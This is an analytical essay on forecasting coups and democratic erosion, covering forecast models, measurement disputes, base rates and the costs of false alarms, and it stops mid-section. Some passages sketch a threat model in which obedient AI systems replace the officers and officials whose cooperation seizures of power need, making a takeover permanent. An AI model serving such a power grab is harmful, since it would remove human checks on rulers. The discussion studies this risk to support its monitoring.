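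The 2017 forecast put the risk in the United States at about 2 percent, 103rd of 161 countries. Ward and Beger attributed even that much to infant mortality, which is higher there than in other rich countries, and noted that they had no way to measure what goes on inside the White House or the Kremlin. This matters for AI-enabled power grabs because companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems. Goldstone and colleagues class the OECD countries as full democracies and China as a full autocracy, the two safest classes in their model. Given these inputs, a structural forecast would probably rate both countries low-risk whatever their leaders did with AI, though nobody has tested this.

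### What event data add

In Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), the same group reported that structural indicators did little to forecast onsets over time, which leaves plenty of room for event data to help. Onsets were also hard to catch without raising many false alarms. With a cutoff of 50 percent, one model found two of 40 onsets and raised no false alarms. With a cutoff of 10 percent, it found 15 but raised 245 false alarms.

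Blair and Sambanis (2020) argued in *Forecasting Civil Wars* that event data could improve forecasts. They picked a small set of event counts that are important in theories of conflict escalation, and reported that these forecast the start of civil wars accurately and over shorter periods than earlier work. Their model beat one built on structural indicators and several whose inputs were chosen without theory.

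Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reran the comparison and got the opposite ranking. The two teams disagreed about how to draw an ROC curve, which is usually a staircase that takes one step up for each actual onset. Blair and Sambanis had used a smooth curve fitted by formula instead, and Beger and colleagues found that the theory-based model lost its lead without the smoothing. In their reply, *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, Blair and Sambanis (2021) called the choice of curve a minor technical question and reported that their model did as well as the alternatives or better on a range of other measures.

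Such a small choice can matter because there are so few onsets. If a test period contains eight onsets and one drops from the top of a model's ranking to the middle, the AUC-ROC falls by about 0.06, which can be enough to change which model scores higher. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, later reanalyzed the comparison and found no significant difference between the models. I think neither side won the exchange, which leaves no reliable figure for how much event data improve on structural indicators.

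The individual cases show more clearly how event data help. The estimate for Ukraine rose as crowds filled Kyiv, and Yemen's rank rose after the August protests and then fell back. In both cases, the event counts added information about timing because the unrest was public. If a conspiracy had produced no unrest, these models would have had little information beyond the structural indicators.

### New wars and old ones

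Many conflict forecasts score well because wars tend to continue. A model that predicts fighting in Sudan next month because there was fighting last month will usually be right, but it gives no warning to a country at peace. In *From newswire to nexus*, Croicu and von der Maase (2025) review the field and judge models based on past violence to be the best available at predicting where an existing conflict will flare up, but say that such models cannot predict when a new one will start.

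Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh have tried to fill this gap with news text instead of coded events. Their software sorts newspaper articles into topics, usually 15 to 25, and tracks how each topic's share of a country's coverage changes. Croicu and von der Maase consider the approach promising for onsets, but object that it discards almost everything in the articles except their topic. Their own language models read the text itself and predicted escalation better than models based on past violence. But they tested these models on the 25 pairs of armed opponents that appeared most often in the news, so the result applies to fights that had already begun.

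ViEWS combines all three kinds of input. According to a notice on ReliefWeb (2025), it correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of ten in 2024. That is useful to aid agencies deciding where to send food, but testing the system's foresight requires comparing its forecasts with a repeat of the previous year's list. According to the same notice, the forecast of deaths in Sudan for 2026 more than doubled within a month as the war worsened, which suggests that the forecast was partly responding to the fighting.

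The project's latest competition is a stricter test. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) asked research teams for a range of possible death tolls with probabilities attached, instead of a single number. The teams had to submit forecasts for each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025 (*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, 2024), and the organizers scored them as the real figures came in. This protects against adjusting a model after the results are known. But the competition still measures only deaths in armed conflict, so a bloodless coup would not count.

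### A score of 0.95

The preprint *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 for a random forest that uses ACLED, GDELT, V-Dem and World Bank data from 2000 to 2023. This is far above the 0.81 for coup attempts.

However, the outcome is not rare in the preprint, which counts 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, or 11.4 percent. That is almost six times the base rate that Baillie and colleagues worked with. Goldstone and colleagues and Baillie and colleagues removed the years in which a crisis was already under way. The preprint's total is exactly 22 years for each of its 265 countries and territories, which suggests that nobody removed those years from its data. If so, many of the 662 events are probably old crises continuing. The number 265 is also odd, since the World Bank lists only 217 economies. Its files also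 have rows for groups such as "Arab World", and if some of these stayed in the data, they would distort the score.

Persistence alone could produce a score this high. Suppose 40 of the 265 had a crisis in three years out of four and the others never had one. That would make 660 events, almost the real total. A model that identified those 40 but had no information about timing would have an AUC-ROC of about 0.98. The preprint lists population size, GDP per person, governance and inflation volatility as its key predictors. Population and GDP per person change slowly, and together they come close to identifying a country.

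How the data are split into training and test sets matters for the same reason. If the test set is a random sample of country-years, the model can learn from a country's records for 2014 and 2016 and then get credit for "forecasting" 2015. Kapoor and Narayanan call this kind of error leakage, because information from the test data gets into the training data. They re-examined several papers reporting that complex machine learning easily beat logistic regression at predicting civil war, and every one of those results failed to reproduce because of leakage. Testing only on the latest years would prevent this kind of leakage, but it would not remove the effect of persistence, since a country in crisis in 2018 is often still in crisis in 2021.

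AUC-ROC can also rise when forecasters use longer periods. When Beger and colleagues converted their monthly estimates into yearly ones, the score on their test data rose from 0.84 to 0.96, although the model was the same. That model still identified only about a quarter of irregular leadership changes at the chosen cutoff.

A more convincing test of the 2026 model would include only countries that were stable the year before, train the model on earlier years, evaluate it on later ones, and report the AUC-PR next to the base rate. Among the models here, the one by Baillie and colleagues came closest to being tested this way, and its one-year forecasts had an AUC-PR of 0.108.

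## Can democratic erosion be forecast, or even measured, from events?

Coup forecasters can start from a list of past coups, but no comparable list exists for democratic erosion, because someone first has to judge whether a country has become less democratic and by how much. V-Dem forecasts the judgments of its own experts. Two other projects recorded erosion event by event, and one of them made monthly forecasts. Political scientists disagree about how far to trust V-Dem's expert scores, and the disagreement has mattered more since March 2026, when V-Dem reported the largest one-year fall in US democracy in its data, which begin in 1789.

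### V-Dem's forecasts

Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) noted in *Varieties of Forecasts* that there was no public system for forecasting adverse regime transitions, and built one. It estimates the chance that a country will drop at least one V-Dem regime class within the next two years. This measure includes a small decline that moves a country into a lower class, but not a large loss of press freedom that leaves its class unchanged.

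V-Dem's *Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* describes a system that gives equal weight to the probabilities from three models: a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs, a random forest, and a gradient-boosted forest, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. The models use more than 400 inputs for 169 countries, including V-Dem's own expert scores, GDP, population and data on which ethnic groups hold power. Only two sources are records of events: Powell and Thyne's list of coups and a Swedish university project's data on armed conflicts. The models don't use counts of protests, arrests or newspaper bans. V-Dem says the models are too complex to identify which inputs drive an estimate, so we can't tell how much the coup and conflict data contribute.

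The team tested the system by training it on data up to a given year, forecasting the next two years, then moving forward a year and repeating the process. For 2010 to 2019 the AUC-ROC was 0.85, meaning that a country that fell a class ranked above one that did not 85 percent of the time. The AUC-PR was 0.45, meaning that if an analyst read down the ranking from the riskiest country and stopped at each one that later fell, on average 45 percent of the countries read so far would be ones that fell. A random ranking would give about 4 percent, the base rate for a two-year period, or roughly seven of 169 countries.

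That is about 11 times better than chance. Baillie and colleagues' instability model did about five times better than chance, and the Predictive Heuristics model of coup attempts about four times. But V-Dem's target is probably easier, because the same experts supply the main inputs and the outcome. A country that scores just above the line between two classes needs only a small change to fall into the lower one, and a model that has the scores can identify such countries without any information about their leaders' plans. It is unknown how much of the 0.45 comes from this, but comparing the system with a simple ranking of countries by their distance from the line would give an answer.

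A companion system, described in Beger, Maxwell and Morgan's *2022-2023 Forecasts*, avoids the problem of the lines by forecasting large changes in six areas, including the media, elections and the checks on government by legislatures and courts. Its "closing events" are falls in an expert-coded index beyond a set threshold, so they are not event data in the usual sense. The forecast for legislatures and courts comes closest to a warning of executive aggrandizement. The models sometimes give a country a high chance of both closing and opening (a large rise) in the same area, which Beger and colleagues take as a sign that the situation is fluid.

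Neither system seems to be running any more. The latest forecasts from both cover 2022 and 2023, and V-Dem's *V-Forecast* overview page still lists the companion system's window as 2020–2021.

### Recording erosion as events

The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset can record steps that general-purpose event ontologies miss. The court-packing law in Norland, which fits no PLOVER type, would go under "Reduction in Judicial Independence". The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook* (2025) separates talk from institutional change. When President Donald Trump attacked the courts on social media in June 2017 for blocking a travel ban, coders recorded a "precursor", a type of event that often comes before erosion. Packing a court is a "symptom", because it is itself erosion. Coders also record resistance, such as a court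 ruling against the executive, and in autocracies they record events that destabilize the regime. Each record includes a written description, and events that last for months get start and end dates, so a long ban on a newspaper doesn't have to be recorded as a single day.

Students at more than 70 universities write country case studies to a common template, and trained human coders turn these into records. Version 7 of the dataset added events from every annual report by Freedom House, a US organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, from 2000 to 2024. This raised the total from 5,985 events to 22,507, in 152 countries between 2000 and 2023. In the summer of 2025, coders checked every record and merged duplicates.

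The supplement to *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion*, by the dataset's creators, reports that events of all kinds became far more frequent after 2000 and peaked in 2018. The creators warn that their early version was most complete for recent years, so the rise may partly reflect better coverage. They also found that precursors are more common in democracies and symptoms in autocracies. This fits the idea that precursors lead to symptoms, but it compares different countries and does not test whether precursors in a given country predict later symptoms there. The dataset is a historical record and has no forecast scores.

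Early versions of the dataset included only countries that were already backsliding, so a model trained on them could not have learned what a false alarm looks like. Version 7 dropped that restriction. Hindsight is probably also a problem. A student writing in 2020 about Turkey will mention the 2004 penal code because of what came afterward, whereas an analyst in 2004 would have had to pick it out from hundreds of other laws. Freedom House writes its reports soon after each year ends, so records based on them should suffer less from hindsight, but they cannot serve as an independent check on Freedom House's own scores.

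Machine Learning for Peace, a University of Pennsylvania project, automated the work and also made forecasts. *Tracking Civic Space in Developing Countries* (Moratz, Springman and colleagues, 2025) describes its collection of over 120 million articles from 2012 to 2024, covering 65 countries in 36 languages. More than 95 percent came from domestic outlets, whereas other event data lean toward international news. Software identified the main event in each article and sorted it into one of 20 types related to civic space, the freedoms people need to influence politics. The resulting data measure how much media attention each type received each month, so one famous arrest covered heavily for weeks counts for more than ten arrests that get little coverage.

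The project combined these series with economic data to forecast each type of event and an overall index of civic space some months ahead. DevLab's forecasting page, *Civic Space*, mentions regular accuracy checks but gives no scores, so users could not tell how far to trust a predicted surge in arrests. The project lost its funding for forecasts in February 2025, after the Trump administration canceled a Pentagon research program and dismantled USAID. The last civic-space forecast dates from November 2024.

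International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes a similar record that is still being updated. Analysts at International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, write monthly reports on events in 173 countries and rate each event's impact on a five-point scale. The reports begin in August 2022, so they cover too few cases of erosion to train a model.

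### Little and Meng against V-Dem

In April 2024, Little and Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that the global decline in democracy scores may partly reflect the judgment of the people who assign them. They collected indicators that require little judgment, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election. Ruling parties were losing about as often as in the late 1990s, and the winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Leaders were evading term limits no more often than before. The evidence on the press was mixed, because governments had jailed more journalists but fewer had been killed for their work.

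Little and Meng give two possible reasons why the experts' scores fell while these indicators did not. Experts may have become harsher as news coverage of backsliding grew, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that the indicators miss. They argue that expert bias explains at least some of the gap but accept that they cannot rule out a shift to subtler methods. Their claim is about the world as a whole, and they do not dispute that Hungary and Venezuela became less democratic.

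Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions, such as ones about election violence, instead of rating a country's democracy as a whole, and its statistical model gives less weight to experts who diverge from their colleagues. Since 2020, new experts have also rated selected dates back to 1900, which should stop them from judging the present in isolation. Knutsen and colleagues tested whether experts had become more pessimistic and found no evidence that they had. But they concede that the model probably could not correct the ratings if all of a country's experts became stricter in the same years.

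They also criticize the alternative, Little and Meng's index. Among countries that score 0.4 or more on V-Dem's electoral index, the two indices correlate at only 0.16, so they measure very different things in the more democratic countries. The time span also matters. Changes over a single year show no clear global trend, but from 2012 to 2022 V-Dem recorded clear declines in 32 countries and clear gains in 11.

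The choice of average matters too. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the level of democracy is 10 percent below its 2012 peak for the average country and 30 percent below its 2003 peak for the average person, a measure that gives more weight to large countries such as India. The headline of *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from EIU, the research arm of The Economist Group, is that democracy stabilized after eight years of decline.

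The creators of the event dataset tested Little and Meng's index on Turkey and Brazil from 2000 to 2020. In each country, seven of its 12 components did not change. In Turkey these included the competitiveness of executive and legislative elections and the existence of term limits. Yet in those years the government remade the Constitutional Court, removed thousands of judges and, by V-Dem's classification, turned the country into an electoral autocracy. In Brazil the unchanged components included succession rules and the legal right to vote, although Nord and colleagues date the start of Brazil's decline to President Dilma Rousseff's impeachment and find that it sped up after Jair Bolsonaro's election in 2018.

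*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* offers a compromise, a model that predicts expert scores from easily observed features. More of its components changed in Turkey (20 of 26), but nearly all of them concern elections and seats in parliament. Some, such as the running total of elections held, rise with every election, even an unfair one.

The test on Turkey and Brazil persuasively shows that the objective indicators can miss erosion. Neither that test nor a dataset with fuller records for recent years can settle whether the experts are right about the global trend. For early warning, that trend matters less than whether the scores are right about a particular country, and the United States has become the hardest case.

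### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Hardly any forecasting system was tracking the risk to US democracy before Trump's second term. V-Dem's published forecasts had ended with 2023, Machine Learning for Peace covered only developing countries, and structural models rated rich democracies as safe. The most specific forecasts came from a November 2024 survey in which Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors US democracy, asked political scientists for the chances of particular events during the term.

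*The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by Andrew Little with Bright Line Watch, checked 69 earlier forecasts of events that would be bad for democracy. The experts had given these events an average probability of 45 percent, and 22 percent happened. Experts who rated US democracy lowest were the most pessimistic and the least accurate. But the group's median forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones very well. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50 percent happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75 percent. Little then used this record to correct the forecasts for Trump's second term. He lowered the chance that Trump would create a board to review and remove generals to 41 percent, from 70 percent. The chance that the Justice Department would drop a prosecution related to the 2020 election or January 6 was very high and stayed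 almost unchanged. On his first day in office, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol.

In the spring of 2025, Democracy Without Borders quoted an expert's bolder prediction that the United States would no longer qualify as a democracy by the end of the summer. But V-Dem's next report still classed the country as an electoral democracy, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026).

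The scores moved at very different times. The surveys in Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) showed the change within weeks of the inauguration. V-Dem and Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) showed it the next year, and International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026) showed it after that.

| Source | When the change appeared | US result |
|---|---|---|
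| Bright Line Watch | February 2025 | Experts' rating fell from 67 to 55 out of 100, then to 53 in April |
| V-Dem | March 2026 | Liberal Democracy Index for 2025 fell from 0.75 to 0.57 |
| Freedom House | Early 2026 | Lost 3 points out of 100 for 2025, still rated Free |
| International IDEA | September 2026 | Nearly half of 30 indicators at their lowest since 1975 |

These sources agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. V-Dem's index fell by 24 percent, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st in the world and lost its classification as a liberal democracy. This was an adverse regime transition, the kind of event V-Dem's discontinued system was built to forecast. Freedom House's score fell by 3 points, or less than 4 percent. An alarm set to go off at a 10 percent fall would have been triggered by V-Dem's index but not by Freedom House's.

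According to V-Dem, only 36 of the 25,464 yearly changes in its data since 1789 were larger falls than this one. Nord and colleagues report that a decline of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Erdoğan in Turkey. The score also had less room to fall because V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores for election quality describe the vote of November 2024.

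Many of the developments behind the scores were public events. Nord and colleagues list the firing of internal watchdogs, called inspectors general, at 17 or more agencies, executive orders against law firms that had represented Trump's opponents, and 225 executive orders in a year when Congress passed 49 laws. They also cite the Trump Action Tracker, which had logged 2,651 actions and statements in the style of authoritarian governments. But the tracker covers only Trump, so its count has no baseline.

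The largest fall was in an area that generated few events. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, mainly because its experts judged that Congress had become unlikely to question or investigate the executive. Event data don't record hearings that are never held, so an analyst could notice a decline only with a complete list of hearings and a count for normal years. The score for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84, although opponents had brought more than 600 lawsuits against the administration. A system that counted events would probably have registered the most activity around the courts, even though the score fell less there.

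Critics of the scores say the experts are biased, as the conservative outlet Liberty Nation does in the title of *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*. Little's findings give the charge some support, because the experts who rated US democracy lowest also overestimated the chance of bad events the most. V-Dem's uncertainty range for 2025, from 0.51 to 0.62, is well below the 2024 score. But the range accounts for disagreement among experts, not for a shift they all make together, a possibility Knutsen and colleagues conceded.

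There is also evidence against the charge that the fall reflects experts' general pessimism. Little found that specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic, though they still overestimated bad events by almost 20 percentage points, and V-Dem relies on country specialists, typically five or more for each indicator. The fall was also uneven, with experts marking down oversight of the president, the rule of law and freedom of expression, while the scores for freedom of association and the right to vote moved little or not at all. General pessimism would probably have lowered all of them. Little and Meng's indicators would not help much here. The ruling party lost the 2024 election and the formal term limit is still in place, so 2025 was an ordinary year by those measures.

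Since then, the experts' rating in Bright Line Watch's surveys has risen, reaching 60 by July 2026, about level with the low point of Trump's first term. By that month, 11 of 37 potential erosion events on the forecasting site Metaculus had occurred. *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) introduced the index that tracks these events by averaging forecasters' probabilities for them, but the index began in December 2025, after most of the fall in the scores. Human forecasters on the site expected the experts' rating to drop to 51 by the end of 2026, while two AI forecasting systems expected 56. In July, 55 percent of the experts said that the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41 percent said that its elections were unfair and its checks weak. V-Dem's experts will rate the November 2026 midterms for its next release.

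## How many false alarms would there be, and what would they cost?

A system that had warned about the United States in late 2024 would have looked very good by March 2026. To judge it fairly, we would also need to know how many other countries it had warned about, because most alarms about rare events are false. Coups and self-coups are rare everywhere, especially in rich democracies.

### How often they happen

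Most coup counts start from Powell and Thyne's list. *Political Fragility*, an IMF working paper by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), uses it to count 491 coup attempts in 97 countries between 1950 and September 2023. That is nearly seven a year, and about half succeeded. The average fell from 12 a year in the 1960s to 3 a year from 2010 to 2019, but there were 15 attempts between 2020 and September 2023.

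News reports and partial counts add up to about 18 coup attempts from 2021 to 2025, of which 11 succeeded. Powell and Thyne counted 13 in Africa from 2021 to 2023, according to Index on Censorship. Myanmar's army took power in February 2021. ADF, a magazine about African militaries, mentions a failed attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) adds coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and a foiled one in Benin, all within eight weeks. The total could change because the Congolese attempt, led by an exiled politician, may not meet Powell and Thyne's definition, and because they announced substantial revisions to their list in August 2026.

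Sudan had two attempts in 2021 and Burkina Faso had two in 2022, so the 18 attempts fall in 16 country-years. With about 170 countries over five years, the base rate is just under 2 percent a year.

Few of these attempts happen in democracies. Cebotari and colleagues found that close to 92 percent of coups since 1950 took place in autocracies. In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) estimated that a new democracy has a 1 in 33 chance of breaking down each year, which falls to 1 in 200 after about two decades because coups become rarer. Svolik found no such drop in the risk of a takeover by the elected leader.

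Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated the risk for the United States from its income, growth and political history. The annual chance that it would stop being a democracy was 0.04 percent by Polity's definition and 0.07 percent by V-Dem's, and the annual chance that it would lose Freedom House's "free" rating was 0.6 percent. The highest estimate is fifteen times the lowest, partly because each project sets a different threshold.

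Self-coups need to be counted separately. Goldsmith's list averages two a year, and another 90 candidates did not fully meet the criteria. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright wrote in Asia Times after South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024 that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945. A third of these came in the most recent decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups. *Incumbent takeovers* has a broader dataset of 495 events by 279 leaders.

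| What the source counts | Period | Events | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts (Cebotari and colleagues) | 1950 to September 2023 | 491 | 6.7 |
| Coup attempts (sum of the reports above) | 2021 to 2025 | About 18 | 3.6 |
| Self-coups (Goldsmith) | 1950 to 2022 | 147 | 2.0 |
| Self-coups by elected leaders (Chin and Wright) | 1945 to 2024 | 46 | 0.6 |
| Leaders' takeovers, sudden or gradual (*Incumbent takeovers*) | 1918 to 2019 | 495 | 4.9 |

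In long-established democracies, the rate of attempts depends almost entirely on which events are counted. Chin and Wright include Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election and President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in South Korea. The Cline Center codes January 6, 2021 as both a dissident coup and a self-coup. If both the American and South Korean cases count, 30 stable democracies had two attempts in the ten years to 2025, a rate of 0.7 percent per country per year. If neither counts, the rate is zero, and two cases are too few to show which rate a forecaster should use.

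### From base rates to precision

Bayes' rule gives the precision of an alarm from the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are true alarms, and the denominator adds the share that are false alarms. The table below gives two examples. In both, the system catches 80 percent of events and wrongly flags 20 percent of countries where no event occurs, roughly as the Task Force model did on its matched sample. The world example uses V-Dem's two-year base rate for adverse regime transitions, 4 percent. The other assumes a rate of 0.1 percent a year, slightly above Treisman's estimate for the United States under V-Dem's definition.

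| | Illustration 1: 170 countries | Illustration 2: 30 stable democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4% | 0.1% a year |
| Expected events | 6.8 | 0.03 |
| True alarms | 5.4 | 0.024 |
| False alarms | 32.6 | 6.0 |
| Precision | 14% | 0.4% |

An analyst covering 170 countries would get 38 alarms, about five of them right. An office that already follows troubled countries could use that list. But V-Dem's base rate has varied between 1.4 and 10 percent from year to year, and the system's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, would vary with it from 5 to 31 percent. The system can therefore seem to get worse when only the base rate has fallen.

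For the 30 stable democracies, the system would raise about six alarms a year, but only one every 42 years would be correct. At a precision of 50 percent, there would be as many false alarms as true ones. The false-positive rate *f* would then have to satisfy *f* × 0.999 = 0.8 × 0.001, which gives about 0.08 percent, 250 times lower than in the illustration.

Even 80 percent recall is a generous assumption for these countries. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by four graduate students, describes models that use conditions such as military influence in government. The models missed both the assault on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023. The students argue that no model of this kind could have detected either event.

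Combining several signals would help if they were independent. An alarm from the system in the table is four times as likely before an event as in a quiet year, so it multiplies the odds of an event by four. If the odds started at 1 to 999, five independent alarms of this quality would raise them to about even. If the monitor waited for all five, recall would drop to 33 percent. Real signals would do worse than this, because counts from the same newspapers tend to be wrong together.

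High recall alone does not make a good warning system. Cebotari and colleagues report that their model gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023 when tested on data it had not been trained on. Its usefulness to a government would have depended on how many countries without a coup also scored high.

### What zero cases can tell us

Nobody has completed an AI-enabled power grab, but the absence of cases puts only a loose limit on the risk. Suppose that every country has the same unknown chance *p* of one each year, and that country-years are independent. The chance of seeing none in *n* country-years is then about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. At the 95 percent level, *n* country-years without a case therefore rule out only rates above about 3/*n*.

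The ceiling depends on which country-years we count. It is 0.03 percent if we count the roughly 10,000 since 1950, but nearly all of those came before any AI system that could have helped someone take over a state. Counting 170 countries over the past three years raises it to 0.6 percent, which would allow about one case a year worldwide. If such systems existed in only ten countries for two years, the ceiling would be about 14 percent a year for each country. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of the risk, which could be close to zero.

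There is also too little past data to confirm that a detector's false-positive rate is low enough. Thirty democracies since 1950 provide about 2,300 country-years. If a detector raised no false alarms in that time, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.13 percent. Confirming the 0.08 percent needed for even odds that an alarm is real would take about 3,750 country-years without a false alarm, or 125 years of data for each country.

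A larger problem is the assumption that *p* stays the same. Treisman found that, foreign occupations aside, no democracy had failed with an income per person above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. In Good Authority, Treisman had earlier put the risk for the United States in 2016 below 1 in 3,000. Treisman warned in both pieces that the pattern could change.

Some of the measures behind these estimates have since recorded changes that the models had rated very unlikely. Polity coded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, though Treisman considers this inconsistent with Polity's own rules. In 2025 the country dropped out of V-Dem's liberal democracies, which Treisman's models had also rated extremely unlikely. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* calls it by far the wealthiest country to face a serious threat of democratic breakdown. However, V-Dem still classes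 it as an electoral democracy and Freedom House still rates it free, so by those two measures the breakdown Treisman thought improbable has not happened.

A small chance that the historical pattern no longer holds can account for most of the estimated risk. In an invented example, an analyst is 90 percent confident that the old pattern holds, with a yearly risk of 0.04 percent, and sees a 10 percent chance that AI has raised the risk to 2 percent. The combined risk is 0.24 percent, six times the historical figure, and about 85 percent of it comes from the possibility that the pattern has changed.

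AI could plausibly cause such a change by doing work that now requires people's cooperation. Soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians only a few (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026, *Coup leaders*). Chin and Wright explain that success depends on coordinating many people, and that most self-coups fail when military and party elites defect. In South Korea, 18 lawmakers from Yoon's own party joined the vote to end martial law. The low historical rate in stable democracies may partly reflect how hard it is to get enough officers and officials to go along. If AI systems could do their work, forecasters could no longer rely on that rate. This is an inference, since there are no cases to test it on.

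### Where to set the threshold

The choice of cutoff depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss and *p* the probability that the event is coming. Raising an alarm carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent carries an expected cost of *pM*. The alarm is worth raising when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

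*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, acting makes sense when the probability of a real event is above 1 percent. At the 14 percent precision in the world illustration, acting on an alarm makes sense if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. For the stable democracies, a miss would have to be about 250 times as bad.

The formula assumes that an alarm prevents all of the harm. If an alarm has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the harm, the benefit is a tenth as large, and the ratio needed for the stable democracies rises from 250 to 2,500.

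The formula also requires real probabilities, which many models do not produce. The LSE students describe a score of about 0.3 for Haiti in 2024 as relatively low, although coup attempts occur in only about 2 percent of country-years. An analyst can use such scores to rank countries, but treating 0.3 as a 30 percent chance and comparing it with *F* / (*F* + *M*) would raise far too many alarms.

### Misses against false alarms

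The argument for a low threshold is that a miss can be catastrophic. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) reports that the conflict that followed Sudan's 2021 coup has displaced over 15 million people. The coup was not the only cause, since the war began in 2023 when the generals behind the coup turned on each other. Meyersson (2016) found that coups against democratically elected leaders clearly harm economic growth, while the estimated effects of coups in autocracies were imprecise and sometimes positive. A miss therefore probably does more harm in a democracy, which is also where alarms are least reliable.

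Past seizures of power have tended to be reversible. Africa has had 111 successful coups since 1950, or about two per country, according to Powell and Thyne's data as given by the Journal of Democracy (2026). The officers who took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 lost it to other officers that September. In August 2026, young soldiers mutinied against the junta that had ruled Niger since 2023, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026).

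A ruler whose police and army consisted largely of obedient AI systems would have less reason to fear a mutiny, so a successful AI-enabled power grab might be permanent. That would make *M* enormous. But if *M* is treated as infinite, the threshold falls to zero and the system should raise an alarm about every country every day. Irreversibility justifies a low threshold, but it doesn't help a monitor with a limited staff decide which country to examine first.

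The first argument for a higher threshold is that false alarms use up investigators' attention. Investigators covering the 30 democracies would handle about 250 false alarms over more than four decades before the first correct one. Few funders would wait that long, and the investigators would reasonably expect the next alarm to be false too. The LSE students suggest comparing each country's risk with its own past average, so that a chronically fragile country doesn't trigger an alarm every year. That would reduce repeated alarms, but not false alarms caused by sudden rises in risk.

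Political forecasters have done much more to measure how often their alarms are wrong than how people react to false alarms. Israel's experience in 1973 may be an example of warning fatigue. In May, Israel called up reservists at a cost of tens of millions of dollars because of signs that Egypt would attack, and no attack came. When similar signs appeared that autumn, the government did not order a large-scale mobilization until the morning of October 6, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Historians mainly blame the delay on the intelligence service's belief that Egypt would not fight without better aircraft, so it is hard to say how much the earlier false alarm contributed.

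Some alarms also look false because they prevented the event they warned of. If a warning leads officers to abandon a coup plot, the record contains an alarm but no coup. This makes measured precision too low by an unknown amount.

False alarms could also help the people a monitor is trying to stop. If a government invented a plot to justify repression, a published coup forecast would make its claim somewhat more credible. Yoon justified martial law by citing a threat from "pro-North Korean anti-state forces". No forecasting system was involved, so the danger that a leader would use one this way is an inference. An alarm about democratic erosion is an accusation against the leader, who could cite repeated false alarms to dismiss the monitor as partisan. Critics already accuse V-Dem's experts of bias.

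Misses damage credibility too, so a monitor that withheld warnings to avoid false alarms could still lose its reputation. According to *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), critics fault political science for failing to anticipate the recent turn against democracy.

Much of this conflict goes away if the response to an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be true, because *F* depends on the response. Six confidential reviews a year of who controls a government's AI systems would cost very little compared with the loss of a democracy, so even a 0.4 percent chance could justify them. That chance is too low to justify publicly accusing a government of planning to seize power, because about 250 such accusations would be false for each true one.

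## What do machine-extracted events get wrong or leave out?

Machine-coded event records contain errors that false-alarm calculations don't account for. Software can misread a story or count it twice, and an increase in news coverage can look like an increase in unrest. Reporters also miss events, and governments keep some out of the news. Missing events matter most when detecting democratic erosion, because leaders who remove checks on their power often weaken the press too.

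### Misread and repeated stories

*Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016), the best-known test of machine coding, compared the protest records in ICEWS and GDELT with those in two other datasets, the Gold Standard Report and SPEED. People coded the Gold Standard Report from local and international news about Latin America, while SPEED combined human and automated coding.

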